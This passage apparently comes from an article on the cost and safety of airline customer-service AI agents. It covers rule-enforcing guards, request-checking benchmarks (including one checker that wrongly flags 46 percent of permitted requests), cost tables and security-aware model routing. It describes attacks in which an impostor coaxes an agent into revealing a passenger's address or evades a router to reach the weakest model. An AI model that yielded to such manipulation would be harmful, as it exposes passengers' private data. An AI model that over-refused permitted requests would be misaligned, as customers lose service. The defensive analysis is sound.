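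In a live simulation, PolicyGuard blocked 72 percent of the actions that would have broken a rule and prompted the agent to try again. The agent still had to find a good action, and the share of tasks it completed within the rules rose only from 10.2 to 16.3 percent. These percentages match five and eight successes in 49 tasks, so the test may have been very small.

Checking the passenger's request before it reaches the agent seems harder. *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) tested six open-weight models on 225 requests and nine company rules. The models had to identify which rule, if any, each request broke. The best model, with 120 billion parameters, scored 55.1 percent. It let through only about 8 percent of the forbidden requests but wrongly flagged 46 percent of the permitted ones.

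Cisneros-Velarde points out that a model with only 1 billion parameters came close, at 53.3 percent. But it did so by approving almost everything, including 94 percent of the forbidden requests. Buyers should therefore ask for a checker's separate rates of missed violations and false alarms. The benchmark deliberately included permitted requests that sound forbidden, so ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer false alarms.

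### Three options compared

The airline can now compare Haiku alone, Opus alone, and Haiku with safeguards. Suppose Haiku fails in 10 of every 10,000 chats and Opus in 4. Safeguards that cost $0.002 per chat stop half of Haiku's failures but wrongly send 50 of every 10,000 chats to staff. As before, a failure causes $150 of harm and a chat handled by staff costs $6. All the failure rates are invented.

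| Option | Model and safeguards | Needless human chats | Total per chat, full loss | Total per chat, 30% of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | $0.001 | $0 | $0.151 | $0.046 |
| Opus alone | $0.040 | $0 | $0.100 | $0.058 |
| Haiku with safeguards | $0.003 | $0.030 | $0.108 | $0.056 |

An airline that bears the full loss would choose Opus, with the safeguarded Haiku a close second. If it bore only 30 percent of the loss, it would choose Haiku without the safeguards, which is the least safe option.

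The result depends heavily on how many chats the safeguards send to staff by mistake. If that number were only 25 in 10,000, the totals for the last option would fall to $0.093 and about $0.041, making it the cheapest choice for both airlines. Better filters could therefore protect passengers even where the law leaves passengers with most of the loss. The airline could also add safeguards to Opus, which would make sense if the two protect against different failures.

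### Sending each message to a different model

An airline can use more than one model. A router is a program that picks a model for each message, usually the cheapest one it predicts will answer well. It sends "When does my flight leave?" to a small model and a complicated rebooking to a larger one.

An easy request can still be risky. An impostor might ask the agent to read back the address on a booking, supposedly to check the spelling. Because the request is very easy, a router that considers only quality and cost will send it to the cheapest model, which may be the one most likely to reveal the address.

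*Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) compared 12 open-weight models and found that the most useful models were often not the most secure. Foundation-Sec-8B ranked first for security but ninth for usefulness, while Qwen3.5-27B ranked ninth for security and fourth for usefulness. The best answer length for usefulness can also differ from the best for security. Qwen3-Coder-30B became much more useful as its limit rose to about 4,000 tokens, but it was most secure at 120 tokens, probably because refusals are short.

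Their router, SCRouter, first estimates the probability *w* that a message is security-sensitive. It then predicts each model's usefulness and security separately and picks the highest score:

score = (1 − *μ*) × [(1 − *w*) × usefulness + *w* × security] − *μ* × cost.

The operator sets *μ*, which says how much cost matters. With *μ* = 0.2 and invented predictions for two models, the choice works like this:

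| Model | Usefulness | Security | Relative cost | Score if *w* = 0.05 | Score if *w* = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Robust | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.72 |

A router sends a question about departure times to a cheap model and a request for an address to a robust one, provided it detects the risk in the second request.

Zhang and colleagues scored routers on a scale where 0 means choosing at random and 100 means always making the best choice. R2-Router and RADAR are earlier routers that use a single measure of quality.

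| Router | Usefulness, familiar sources | Security, familiar sources | Usefulness, new sources | Security, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRouter | 52.9 | 72.0 | 49.6 | 47.3 |
| R2-Router | 49.4 | 39.1 | 32.5 | 0.3 |
| RADAR | 44.9 | 27.4 | 38.3 | 19.9 |

On messages from new sources, R2-Router was no better than chance at recognising which were security-sensitive, and some other routers were worse than chance. SCRouter did much better, but the share of security-sensitive messages it recognised fell from 99.6 percent for familiar sources to 74.2 percent for new ones. It treated the messages it missed as ordinary, so an attacker who finds a harmless-sounding way to ask could deliberately get the weakest model. The test used single messages and no tools, so it doesn't cover an impostor who builds up to the request over ten turns.

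For an airline, a fixed rule may work better than predicting which messages are risky. Its software could switch from Haiku to the more robust Opus whenever a conversation needs passenger records or payments, however harmless the message sounds. If one chat in ten switches, the average cost is about half a cent per chat, compared with four cents if Opus handles every chat. Haiku could still make a false promise about a refund before the switch, because it needs no tool to do that.
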